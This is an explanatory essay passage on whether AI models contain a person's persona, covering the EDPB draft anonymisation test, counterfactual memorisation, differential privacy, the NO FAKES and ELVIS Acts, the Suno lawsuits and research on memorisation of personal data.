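- Suno's own description of "Stone Blues in My Shoes", with the name left out. This shows whether his name adds anything beyond a genre, a tempo and a list of instruments.
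- The name of another electric blues singer from Chicago of about the same age. Listeners who know both men would sort the songs without seeing the prompts.
- Guy's name together with an unsuitable genre, such as a sea shanty. If the voice stays recognisable when the blues has gone, the system has something that belongs to him and not to the style.

The number of songs a listener sorts correctly can be compared with chance. With forty songs, chosen at random for each singer, a listener who is only guessing would get about twenty right, and thirty or more about once in nine hundred attempts. The tester should also keep every song the system produces. The plaintiffs' lawyers present a selection and have dozens more on file, and Suno's software makes a different song each time, so a reader cannot tell how often a name produced nothing recognisable.

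None of these prompts would reveal which component holds the information. Someone would have to read the text that reaches the music model. Suno can do this, and the plaintiffs may be able to demand it now that the case is continuing. If the name is intact in that text, and listeners who aren't told whose voice it is identify it as Guy's, the retrieval argument is strong for the voice as well as for the facts.

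Even so, the voice might not have come from his recordings. The plaintiffs themselves stress that Guy influenced a generation of guitarists. A model trained on tribute acts and on videos labelled "in the style of Buddy Guy" might pass all these tests without having processed anything he played.

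## The view that a person is in the model only if their own data changed it

On the third view, whether Buddy Guy is in Suno's music model depends on what would happen if Suno trained it again without his recordings. If prompting it with his name still produced the same voice, the voice would have to come from other material, such as the tribute acts. If the voice disappeared, the original model had needed his recordings to produce it, so he would count as being in that model. European regulators have drafted a similar legal test.

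### John Smith's data, removed

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain when information counts as anonymous under the GDPR. The Board adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. No final version had appeared by November, when Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) used the consultation text in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that most of the text of such drafts usually survives consultation.

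In paragraph 82 of the draft, on AI models, the EDPB treats a model as data condensed into correlations and notes that a user can learn something new about a person by prompting the model with what they already know. Such an inference counts against the model's anonymity only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must rely on the data for something that general knowledge or data about the wider population could not provide.

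The draft illustrates this with the sentence "Green is a popular colour", from which somebody might guess that a man called Connor likes green. The guess is personal data because it is about Connor, but the sentence is not, because nobody needed information about him to write it or to make the guess.

To find out whether an inference relies on someone's data, the EDPB would ideally trace how the inference arose. For systems too opaque for that, paragraph 71 proposes a with-and-without comparison, which a footnote sets out for a man called John Smith:

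1. Take the original data, D, and make a copy, D′, from which everything relating to John Smith is missing.
2. Put both through the same process, A. For an AI model, A is the training, and the results A(D) and A(D′) are two models.
3. Try to infer some property of John Smith from each model, with the same background information.
4. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from the population at large. If it works only with A(D), it relies on his data.

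A(D′) may well answer a question about John Smith correctly, for instance because it has learned about other people in his town. So a correct answer from A(D) is not by itself evidence that his data contributed anything.

The draft is less clear about results in between. Paragraph 71 covers an inference that works *only* with John Smith's data, whereas another footnote requires a "significantly different" belief, of a kind "on which an action could turn". Brännvall and colleagues also point out that the draft does not specify whether the comparison applies to a model's weights or to its answers. For a persona it has to apply to the answers, because two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights even on identical data. A difference between the weights of A(D) and A(D′) would therefore show nothing about John Smith.

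### Where the points come from

Suppose a developer trains a model on everything, including Orrock's columns and what others wrote about her. The same developer then trains a model on everything except the material relating to her. A tester collects two hundred yes-or-no questions that she answered in columns published after training ended, and asks both models to predict her answers, giving her name, job and town each time. With her data in training, the model predicts 62% of her opinions correctly. Without it, the figure is 55%. (The scores are invented, and each is an average over several training runs.)

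The full model answers 62% of the two hundred questions about Orrock's opinions correctly, but only 7 percentage points of that score, or 14 questions, depend on her data. Tossing a coin would get 50%. The model trained without her data gets 55%, presumably because it has learned what columnists in seaside towns tend to think. The full model had the same information about other columnists and could have reached 55% from that alone.

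Those 14 questions are a net gain. Her data might have corrected thirty answers and spoiled sixteen, for example by leading the model to predict that she would oppose something she in fact liked. The figure also combines all topics. If the whole gain comes from questions about the harbour board, the model has learned about one quarrel, and the gain is not evidence that it can predict her judgement in general.

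Whether a 7-point difference would satisfy the EDPB depends on which passage of the draft is applied. If the full model reliably predicts her view of a new harbour wall and the other model reliably gets it wrong, that inference relies on her data. But over all two hundred questions, it is hard to think of an action that would depend on the difference between 55% and 62%. For example, a council deciding whether to brief her about the parking charge would do the same at either figure.

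Most published scores for imitating people lack this kind of comparison. Li and colleagues, for instance, had no copy of GPT-4.1 trained without their public figures' data, so nobody knows how much of its score on the interview questions came from guessing, general knowledge, or knowledge of the individuals.

### Four hundred models

Chance differences between training runs can easily hide the effect of one document, so a single pair of models is not enough. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, dealt with this by averaging over many models. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

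mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that do not.

A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. In the experiments, M was the share of tokens in x for which the model's first guess was right. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same definition.

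They trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents, giving every model a random quarter of the collection. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Reusing the same 400 models for all two million documents in a collection kept the amount of computation practical. When they ranked documents by memorisation using separate groups of models, the rankings agreed closely once each group had about 100 models.

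Among the news articles, an announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that including it in the training data raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A report about a suspended Texas school student scored 0.28. Articles about share options, all written from one template, scored about 0.04, because models trained without one of them had still seen many others like it. The measure therefore distinguishes between what a model could learn only from one document and what it could have learned elsewhere, as the third view requires. The scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary training, since these models went through their data sixty times.

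A persona also has to show up in text that the person never wrote. Zhang and colleagues have a second measure that comes closer to this. They call it influence, and it uses the same subtraction but scores the models on a different document, x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = average of M(A(S), x′) with x in training − average of M(A(S), x′) without it.

The largest influences were between near-copies. An agency report about Pope Benedict XVI's memoirs raised accuracy by 12 points on almost the same report from another website. For most unseen articles, no single training document made a noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against personas because the models had only about 112 million weights and the experiment removed one document at a time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show strong influence between texts that share meaning but no wording. An imitation of Orrock on seafront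 parking would have to depend on that kind of influence, and on the combined effect of nine hundred columns.

The method is harder to apply to people than to documents. If each model is trained on a random quarter of all documents, nearly every model's training data will include some two hundred of Orrock's nine hundred columns. The chance that it includes none of them is (3/4)⁹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹¹². The experimenter would have to randomly include or leave out all of a person's documents together, and would first have to decide which documents belong to whom.

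Even a clear difference between models trained with and without Orrock's columns would not be enough to show that a model contains her persona. Her columns may be the best source on the dredging of the harbour, so that a model trained without them gives worse answers about silt. Her data caused that difference, but it has nothing to do with her as a person. The third view therefore gives a necessary condition, but the behaviour must also be specific and faithful to her.

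### A bound fixed before training

Differential privacy approaches the same comparison from the other side. The developer designs the training so that leaving one person out cannot change the result much, and proves a limit in advance. A training method A has this property, with a bound ε (epsilon), if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of outcomes O,

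probability that A(D) gives an outcome in O ≤ e^ε × probability that A(D′) does.

In practice, the training software limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise at every step. Many guarantees also allow a very small probability that the bound fails, which the examples here omit.

With ε = 1 the factor is e¹ ≈ 2.72. Suppose that models trained without Orrock's data would correctly guess 2014 as the year of her quarrel in 5% of attempts. Models trained with her data can then name it in at most 5% × 2.72 ≈ 13.6% of attempts, averaged over the randomness in both training and answering. A model that had learned the year would name it almost every time, and the bound rules this out whatever the wording of the prompt.

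The bound also limits what anyone can learn about whether her data was used at all. Take an investigator who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it was:

- A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
- With ε = 1, evidence from the model can multiply the odds by at most 2.72, which gives 0.302.
- Odds of 0.302 correspond to a probability of 0.302 ÷ 1.302, or about 23%.

An investigator who started out 50% sure which of the two models they had could become about 73% sure. Brännvall and colleagues explain that if nobody can tell with much confidence which model they have, nothing else they infer from it can depend heavily on her data. The draft guidelines do not mention differential privacy, but Brännvall and colleagues connect it with paragraph 71.

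A stranger might think it 10% likely that Orrock opposes the parking charge, then raise this to 80% after consulting a model trained only on other columnists. Differential privacy does not prevent that, because it compares the belief someone forms from a model trained with her data with the belief they would have formed from one trained without it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls such comparisons "posterior-to-posterior", since both beliefs come after seeing a model's output. The guarantee therefore does not cover inferences from the population, and the EDPB treats Connor and the colour green the same way.

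How much the bound protects a writer depends on what the developer counted as one unit of data. Suppose the bound is 0.1 *per record* and each column is a record. Bounds add up across records, so a writer with 40 columns has a total of 40 × 0.1 = 4. The odds can then change by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55, and the investigator who started at 10% can end at 86%. For Orrock, with nine hundred columns, the total is 90 and the factor exceeds 10³⁹, so the bound gives her no practical protection. To give her a total of 1, the developer would need a bound of about 0.001 per column, or would have to treat all her data as one unit from the start.

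A total of 90 means that the guarantee no longer rules out that she is in the model, but it doesn't show that she is. A guarantee strong enough to rule it out needs more noise, which protects Orrock but makes the model worse at everything else, so developers of large models usually choose loose bounds. According to Brännvall and colleagues' summary of the US standards institute's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), values of ε below 1 are reasonable, many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and values near 20 do not always protect people meaningfully.

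### Copies that cover for one another

The model can perfectly recite the sentence from Orrock's bus shelter column that became a joke. It could still do so if her column were removed from the training data, because hundreds of websites repeat the sentence. Her column therefore scores close to zero on counterfactual memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found that, among some 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, counterfactual memorisation fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Methods that look for copied text in a model's output find instead that memorisation rises with duplication.

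The second and third views therefore differ most on the most widely copied texts. A zero is the right answer to whether this particular web page mattered, but a strange answer to whether her sentence is in the model. The test would give zero for each copy removed on its own, yet the model could hardly have learned the sentence without any of them. A supporter of the third view can fix this by removing all the copies together. But someone then has to find every copy, including translations and paraphrases, and missing one makes the person look less present than they are.

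Partial copies cause the same trouble. The unfriendly blog's quotations and Orrock's own columns can replace each other as sources for her opinions. The invented scores might break down like this:

| Left out of training | Her opinions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Only her own columns | 60% |
| Only what others wrote about her | 61% |
| Both | 55% |

How much her columns contribute depends on what else is in the training set. Removing only her columns lowers the score by 2 points, so a company that did this could report that she was barely in the model. But if what others wrote is already gone, removing her columns lowers the score by 6 points, from 61 to 55.

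### Which data is hers

The test in the draft guidelines would compare the first and last rows of the table. The EDPB defines a person's record as all the data known to relate to that person, and information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. Orrock's record would therefore include the blog and the readers' letters about her as well as her columns. This seems right for a privacy complaint, since a fact about her can hurt her no matter who wrote it down. But if she wants payment for the use of her work, she would want to know what her columns contributed, and the blogger's opinions of her are irrelevant.

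Different people's records also overlap, as the draft's glossary recognises. Orrock's columns about the harbour board are also about its chairman, so testing whether the chairman is in the model means training it without much of her work. If the model then imitates Orrock less well, the test has unintentionally removed some of her too.

The word "known" creates another gap. The websites that copied the bus-shelter joke do not name Orrock, so whoever assembles the training data may not know that the sentence is hers. On a literal reading, removing all the data known to relate to her would leave those copies, with her exact words, in the training data.

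Other people's data can reveal things about a person even when it isn't about them. Genetic data is the extreme case. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that relatives' genetic information can identify somebody in a dataset. Removing the files that bear that person's name would not prevent this. Brännvall and colleagues mention families as a limit of differential privacy for the same reason. Musical influence is somewhat similar. A video labelled "in the style of Buddy Guy" names him, so it arguably relates to him. A young guitarist's record that borrows his phrasing without mentioning him presumably does not. If the model learned Guy's phrasing from a thousand such records, removing everything that relates to him would leave much of his manner in place, and the comparison would attribute it to the population at large. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether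 a style that many people have taken up still belongs to the person who started it.

### The price of a second model

Running the comparison on a leading model would require repeating its pre-training enough times to average out chance, and no company will do this for every complaint like Orrock's. Smaller models are affordable but have less capacity to represent her, so a result of zero from one of them would be little evidence about the model she is complaining about.

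Brännvall and colleagues also note that nobody can repeat the comparison once a developer has deleted the training data. The EDPB offers a fallback for such cases, in which the developer shows that general knowledge or information about the population at large would have been enough for the inference. For Orrock's opposition to the parking charge, that might mean showing that a model whose training ended before her first column predicts it just as well. The fallback could work for her opinions, but it would be hard to use for the year of her quarrel, which general knowledge would not supply.

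Differential privacy avoids retraining, but the developer must have chosen it before training the model, and it only puts an upper limit on the effect of a person's data, which the comparison would estimate. For an existing model trained in the ordinary way, the third view defines what it would mean for Orrock to be in the model but offers no affordable way to find out. Cheaper tests have to be used instead of the comparison, and if one of them finds no effect, it may only be because the test was too weak.

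### A likeness made from other people

The draft guidelines describe a bank that studies its past loans and finds that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay. The bank then infers that a new applicant with those attributes, who was never in the data, is a high risk. The EDPB says that this does not count against the anonymity of the loan data, although the inference is personal data about the applicant and might well lead the bank to refuse the loan.

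A model trained on nothing by or about Orrock could harm her in a similar way. Someone gives it her name, job and town and asks for a column in favour of closing the lifeboat station. The column is competent, local people believe she wrote it, and she loses half her readers. The model would have produced much the same column with or without her data, so on the third view she was not in it. Supporters of the view can reasonably call this the useful answer, because it shows that deleting her data would not have protected her. Her complaint is against the person who put her name on the column, and perhaps against the company that let them.

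The view is harder to defend for conventional people. Desmond Pell, a hypothetical colleague of Orrock's, agrees with every other columnist on the coast and writes exactly as they do. A model predicts 90% of his opinions whether or not it was trained on his data. By this test, the model contains nothing of Pell, even though it imitates him very well, but contains a little of Orrock, whom it imitates badly. One can argue that this result is right because Pell has nothing specific to him for a model to contain. But if his newspaper dismissed him and published the model's columns under his name, retraining the model without his data would change neither the columns nor his situation.

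## The view that replication depends on what a product is built and sold to do

The fourth view holds that a company replicates someone when it builds or sells a product to stand in for them. The contents of the model's weights are at most evidence of how it did so. Desmond Pell's complaint, for example, is about what his newspaper did, and he could make the same complaint if the paper had hired a human mimic.

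Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports the estate's allegation that an advertising agency working for Coca-Cola hired a Cash tribute singer so that an advert would sound as much like Cash as possible. The case involves no AI model whose weights could contain Cash, yet the estate could have made much the same complaint about a song generator. A bill now before the US Congress applies the same reasoning to AI products.

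### What counts as a digital replica

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 4591, would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Under subsection (a)(2), a digital replica has to meet three conditions:

- A computer newly generated it, and it is "highly realistic".
- It is "readily identifiable" as the voice or visual likeness of an individual.
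- It forms part of a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which that individual did not actually perform or appear, or which materially alters the fundamental character of what they did.

A model's weights can hardly meet this definition, since nobody can recognise a voice in a list of numbers. The model's outputs can be replicas, and a separate rule in the bill about products covers the software that makes them.

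The definition also leaves out text. An app that writes columns in Orrock's style, predicts her opinions correctly and signs her name does not produce a digital replica. If other software then reads a column aloud in a synthetic copy of her voice, the recording is a replica, even if the words are nothing like hers. Grammarly's withdrawn feature, which offered written comments in the names of real authors, would also fall outside the definition.

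The bill does not specify who must find the voice "readily identifiable". Orrock's sister and a stranger might well disagree about a recording.

### Three tests for a product

Subsection (c)(2) makes two kinds of conduct unlawful. Paragraph (A) covers making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Paragraph (B) covers making available a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

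1. Its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas.
3. Its provider, or someone working with the provider and with the provider's knowledge, promotes it as a product designed to produce them.

The three tests closely follow those that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 applies to tools for breaking copy protection. Under that law, a company that sells software for copying protected DVDs can be liable while the company that made the computer is not, although the software is useless without one.

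A provider is liable only if its product meets a test and the provider knows, or wilfully avoids knowing, that it does. For platforms that host other people's uploads, the bill generally requires a formal notice or a court order instead of this knowledge.

If a user publishes an unauthorised replica, subsection (d)(1)(A) protects the company that supplied the software from liability merely for supplying it, unless the software meets one of the three tests. The safe harbour's heading refers to products "capable of producing digital replicas", so the drafters plainly had general models, or at least general tools, in mind.

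### From committee to the Senate floor

Sponsors introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes this as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026) reports. The version that returned to the Senate on 24 June replaces the whole text but keeps the definition of a digital replica, the three tests and the safe harbour for capable products word for word.

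The committee's text also changes a replica "that was not authorized" to a replica "the use of which was not authorized". Exclusions for news and satire that once covered replicas "produced or used" for those purposes now mention only use. These small edits shift the bill's focus further from how people make replicas towards how they use them.

Under a new limit on liability, someone who publishes a replica is not liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. If a speech model happened to generate Pell's voice without having processed any recording of him, whoever published the result could rely on this limit. It is the closest the bill comes to the with-and-without comparison. But it does not cover famous people whose voices have commercial value. The bill can treat a likeness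 of them as a replica even if it was made without their data, although a publisher who had not noticed the resemblance might still avoid liability for lack of knowledge. The limit does not apply to the three product tests.

On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but now raised free speech concerns, including about satirical sites such as The Onion. The bill already excludes satire and parody, but only where the use is "consistent with the public interest", a vague condition that could worry satirists. His objection left the bill without a Senate vote. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January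 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Elvis Presley and the ELVIS Act

Tennessee already has a similar rule about tools in its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024. The Act makes people liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public when they know that the person has not authorised it. Another clause covers anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or other tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The word "function" may make this clause broader than the federal design test, because a tool's main function could be whatever its users mostly do with it, regardless of what its maker intended. The Act isn't confined to AI, and the Cash estate is suing Coca-Cola under it over a human singer's imitation of Cash.

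Donaldson notes that the federal bill would leave the ELVIS Act in force. The bill preserves claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025, including claims about products merely "capable of producing" replicas. A company inside the federal safe harbour could therefore still lose a lawsuit in Tennessee.

Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno on 6 November 2026 in a federal court in northern California. They and a second group of plaintiffs also allege copyright infringement of 859 works (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). They submitted nearly 50 recordings made with Suno, which they say contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's. The complaint alleges that users can get a song in a voice like Presley's just by entering lyrics that contain his name (송, 2026, *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다*). Suno replied that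 it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and works with outside firms to screen lyrics and uploaded audio (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

Neither So nor Henderson specifies which part of the ELVIS Act the plaintiffs rely on, and the choice affects what they must prove. Under the clause on tools, they would have to show that producing people's voices or likenesses without permission is Suno's *primary* purpose or function. That looks hard, because the software also makes birthday songs and techno. Fifty recordings could prove that it can imitate Presley, but not that this is its primary purpose. The provision on making a voice available suits the plaintiffs better, because it depends on what the company knew. Suno's filter could help either side there, since it suggests both that the company does not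 want imitations of named singers and that it knew its software might produce them.

The plaintiffs accuse Suno of exploiting Presley's identity for money, which is a complaint about a product, but they also write that his identity "is stored on servers". The complaint about the product does not depend on the claim about storage. If that claim is true, part of the remedy they seek may not remove his identity. They want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies of the works, including those in its datasets, but deleting the recordings would not change the weights of a model already trained on them.

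The federal bill could not help in this case even if it passed, because it covers only conduct after enactment. It could help the estate later. Presley died in 1977, and the committee's version lets the heirs of people who died long ago register their rights if they can show recent authorised public use. The estate could renew its registration every five years, until 2047 at the latest.

### A file for one person

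It is debatable whether Suno's software is "for" imitating Presley, but an adapter trained on one person is much more clearly for imitating that person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt analysed the metadata of publicly downloadable models on two repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai. They identified almost 35,000 image-model variants for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Most were on Civitai. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

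Ninety-six percent of these variants targeted women, and many of the listings indicated that they were meant for making intimate images without consent. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Uploaders often used low-rank adaptation, the usual method for making an adapter. It needed as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

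Metadata shows what an uploader offers a file for, but not whether its pictures look like the person. The count probably includes some poor likenesses and misses files with uninformative labels. Under the fourth view, though, replication depends largely on what a product is offered for. The less famous targets also show how little this kind of replication depends on the general model. An image generator may well have learned nothing about a woman with a few thousand followers, so that her name alone would produce a stranger's face, but someone with twenty photographs of her can still replicate her.

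The bill's rules for hosts would matter as much as its rules for uploaders. A repository that removes an adapter after a valid notice would generally be protected, but a site would lose this protection if its *primary function* is to distribute products that meet the three tests. A repository that also carries thousands of adapters for painting styles and invented characters could argue that its primary function is something else. After a notice, some hosts would also have to find and remove matching copies of a replica, but that duty covers the recording or picture, not the product that made it, so if someone uploaded the same adapter again, the woman it depicts would have to send another notice.

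### One voice, three products

Suppose Orrock reads her columns on local radio. A company trains a general speech model on a huge number of broadcasts, including hers, and sells it as an app that reads any text aloud. A rival licenses the model with its weights unchanged and adds a menu of two hundred named radio presenters, one of them Orrock. A listener trains an adapter for the model on recordings of her programme and puts it online, and none of the three has asked her permission.

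| Test | General model | Same model with a name menu | Adapter trained on Orrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary design | Not met | Arguable | Met |
| Limited other use | Not met | Probably not met | Met |
| Marketing | Not met, unless the company advertises imitations | Probably met | Met if the listing names her |

The safe harbour covers the general model even if typing Orrock's name produces a perfect copy of her voice. If a user published a fake interview with her, the user would be liable rather than the company.

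For the app with the menu, the design test depends on how much of the app counts as the product. The menu's only use is to produce particular people's voices, but most customers may want the app for audiobooks. The marketing test is simpler, since a button with Orrock's name on it advertises her voice. The app might meet this test even if the button produced a generic older woman's voice that sounded nothing like hers, because the test depends on how the company promotes the product. With a written licence from Orrock, which the bill limits to ten years for a living adult, the company could lawfully offer the same button, and none of these differences involves a change to the weights.

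The listener could rename the adapter "harbour_7" and remove her name from the listing. That would avoid the marketing test but not the other two, because the file would still do nothing except produce her voice. An individual who shared it would owe $5,000 per product, however many people downloaded it, or her actual losses plus any profits if those came to more. The bill would not cover an adapter that the listener never shared, since it applies to products made available to others.

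An adapter trained on her written columns would meet none of the tests, however well it wrote. Neither would the copies of GPT-4o that Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned on individual novelists. The bill therefore misses some of the clearest cases of replicating a persona. A legislature could keep the three tests and extend the definition to text, but it would then have to say when a style belongs to one person, a question that is easier to avoid with voices.

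### Disclaiming the purpose

The obvious weakness of this approach is that a company selling a capable general model can easily disclaim the purpose of imitating people. The company that sells the reading app doesn't need a menu or an adapter if users can get an imitation of Orrock by typing her name. It can forbid imitation in its terms of use, install a filter that misses misspellings, and describe the app as a reading aid. If users make a million recordings a day and 3% of those recordings imitate real people, the app produces 30,000 imitations a day, yet 97% of its use is for something else.

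Under the bill, a disclaimer is no defence, so a company cannot excuse an unauthorised replica by labelling it as AI-generated. But this rule does not help anyone prove that a general product meets one of the three tests.

The tests leave a larger gap for voice cloners. Suppose an app's only function is to copy whatever voice a user uploads. Read literally, the design test and the limited-use test do not cover it, because its designers had no "specifically identified individual" in mind. The marketing test would apply only once the company promoted the app with somebody's name. It is strange to prohibit an adapter that copies one columnist but allow an app that copies anybody.

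Defenders of the approach can reply that liability for capability would reach almost every model. If twenty photographs and fifteen minutes can turn a downloadable image model into a source of fake pictures of a particular woman, as Hawkins and colleagues report, then the model can replicate nearly anyone alive, including people who appear nowhere in its training data. Its developer could not prevent this by removing people from the data. A rule based on capability would also cover ordinary photo-editing software in skilled hands. The victim would still have a claim against whoever published the replica, and the bill lets her obtain a subpoena requiring a platform to identify the uploader.

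This reply works against a rule based on capability alone, but it is less persuasive when a company has done more than build a capable model. The plaintiffs in *Isbell v. Suno* allege that Suno paired recordings with performers' names during training, which Suno's statement about metadata appears to deny. If the plaintiffs are right, the pairing would be some evidence of design, whatever the filter does now. Training labels, internal tests and usage logs could help a court decide whether imitation was an aim or a side effect. But a company can know about a side effect without designing for it. If an internal test had shown before release that a model could sing like Presley, the test would prove that the company knew, but the product could still meet none of the three federal tests.

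## Does remembering a person's data amount to holding their persona?

The product view largely does not depend on the weights, but the other three views depend on what the weights hold. Researchers have best measured a model's ability to repeat its training data, and supporters of those three views interpret the measurements differently. On the retrieval view, a model that recites one of Orrock's columns contains the column, and many would add that it contains Orrock too. A supporter of the patterns view can accept that the model contains the column, attribute this to too many copies on the web, and deny that reciting it makes the model any more like her.

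### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

Work on this began in earnest in 2021, when researchers got GPT-2 to output hundreds of passages from its training data, some of them rare and sensitive, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. The standard test for verbatim memorisation now gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it outputs the other 50 exactly. A test for associative memorisation instead gives a person's name, as in "The email of Wendy Orrock is", and checks whether the model supplies the fact. This is much closer to what a persona requires, because the prompt identifies her by name rather than by fifty tokens of her prose.

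A single attempt can mislead, since a chatbot normally picks each token at random according to its probability. The same prompt may produce a passage once and never again. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how often the passage would come out. The chance of an exact fifty-token continuation is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each p is the probability of the right token given everything before it. If every right token has a probability of 90%, P is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. For ordinary prose that the model has never seen, at about 3 bits per token, P is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or roughly one in 10⁴⁵. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorised if P is at least 0.1%. That looks low, but it takes an average of about 87% per token to get there.

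If each attempt reproduces the passage with probability P, a tester needs log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − P) attempts to see it at least once with probability c. When P is 0.1%, a 50% chance of seeing the passage takes 693 attempts, and nothing distinguishes a correct output from the hundreds of wrong ones. The passage is in the weights, but it is of little use to anyone who doesn't already have a copy to check against.

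### Invented people, inserted on purpose

Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how many pages in the training data mention a particular real person, or what the model would have output without those pages. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inventing people. They trained pairs of models on the same English web text, but added biographies, book passages, chat logs and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers randomly chose how many times each added text appeared, from 0 to 256. The additions made up less than 0.1% of the tokens in total.

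This is close to the with-and-without comparison in the EDPB's draft, but run for many people at once. It also avoids having to decide which data belongs to whom, because no blogger has written about a nonexistent person.

More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the 8-billion-weight models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Timing mattered too. Wei and colleagues trained six more models in which the insertions appeared only during part of the training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had met them throughout. (The date on a web page is irrelevant here. What counts is when the training software reaches it.)

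If memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set, sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens are equivalent to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, a realistic training set size for a large model. This is a rough guide, because such models usually have far more than 8 billion weights, and larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text. Still, most of the web's information about Orrock appears on only one page or a handful of pages.

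One of the invented people is Dora Sloan, an American born in Phoenix, Arizona. Her biography also gives her college, birth date, email address, sport (competitive diving) and a long ID number. When the prompt contained all but one detail of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail almost every time after only sixteen copies. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the name. The gap was clearest for ID numbers, which the models could complete at the end of a full biography, but given only the name they produced a generic sentence. Sloan's number is therefore in the model by the verbatim test but not by the associative test.

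Varied wording narrows the gap. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that another language model had reworded, so that each copy gave the same facts in different words. With all the surrounding details in the prompt, the larger model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 89%. But with only the name in the prompt, it did better than the model trained on identical copies, at least for the biographies with the most copies. This is probably because identical copies let a model rely on the exact words that come before a fact, whereas in reworded copies the name is one of the few things that stay the same. Many different pages about someone may therefore contribute more to a persona than the same number of copies of one page.

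### Prompts that give away the answer

The models that had never seen the inserted biographies could still often name a person's nationality from the name alone, because they had learned from the rest of the web which names are common in which countries, and because the United States was the most common nationality. A model that correctly calls Dora Sloan American may therefore be guessing, whereas a correct ID number is excellent evidence of memory.

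A model can also guess in a subtler way, by learning the general pattern of these biographies. Models trained on some of them assigned higher probability to the others too, including those the random draw had left out. So the fairest baseline for Sloan is how well the same model does on invented people it was not trained on.

Real contact details invite more elaborate guesses. Suppose Orrock's email address is her full name at Gmail. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, score how much of such an answer a prompt gives away. They find the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, and divide it by the length of the answer. For an email address they do this separately for the two parts, ignoring spaces, dots and the ".com", and then average the results by length. With the prompt "The email of Wendy Orrock is",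 the sum goes as follows:

- The name part, "wendyorrock", has 11 characters, and the prompt contains all of them: 11 ÷ 11 = 1.
- The provider, "gmail", has 5 characters, and the word "email" in the prompt supplies four of them: 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.
- The whole address scores (11 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.94.

A model could produce this address without having seen it. It would only need to have learned that people use their names in addresses and that many of them use Gmail.

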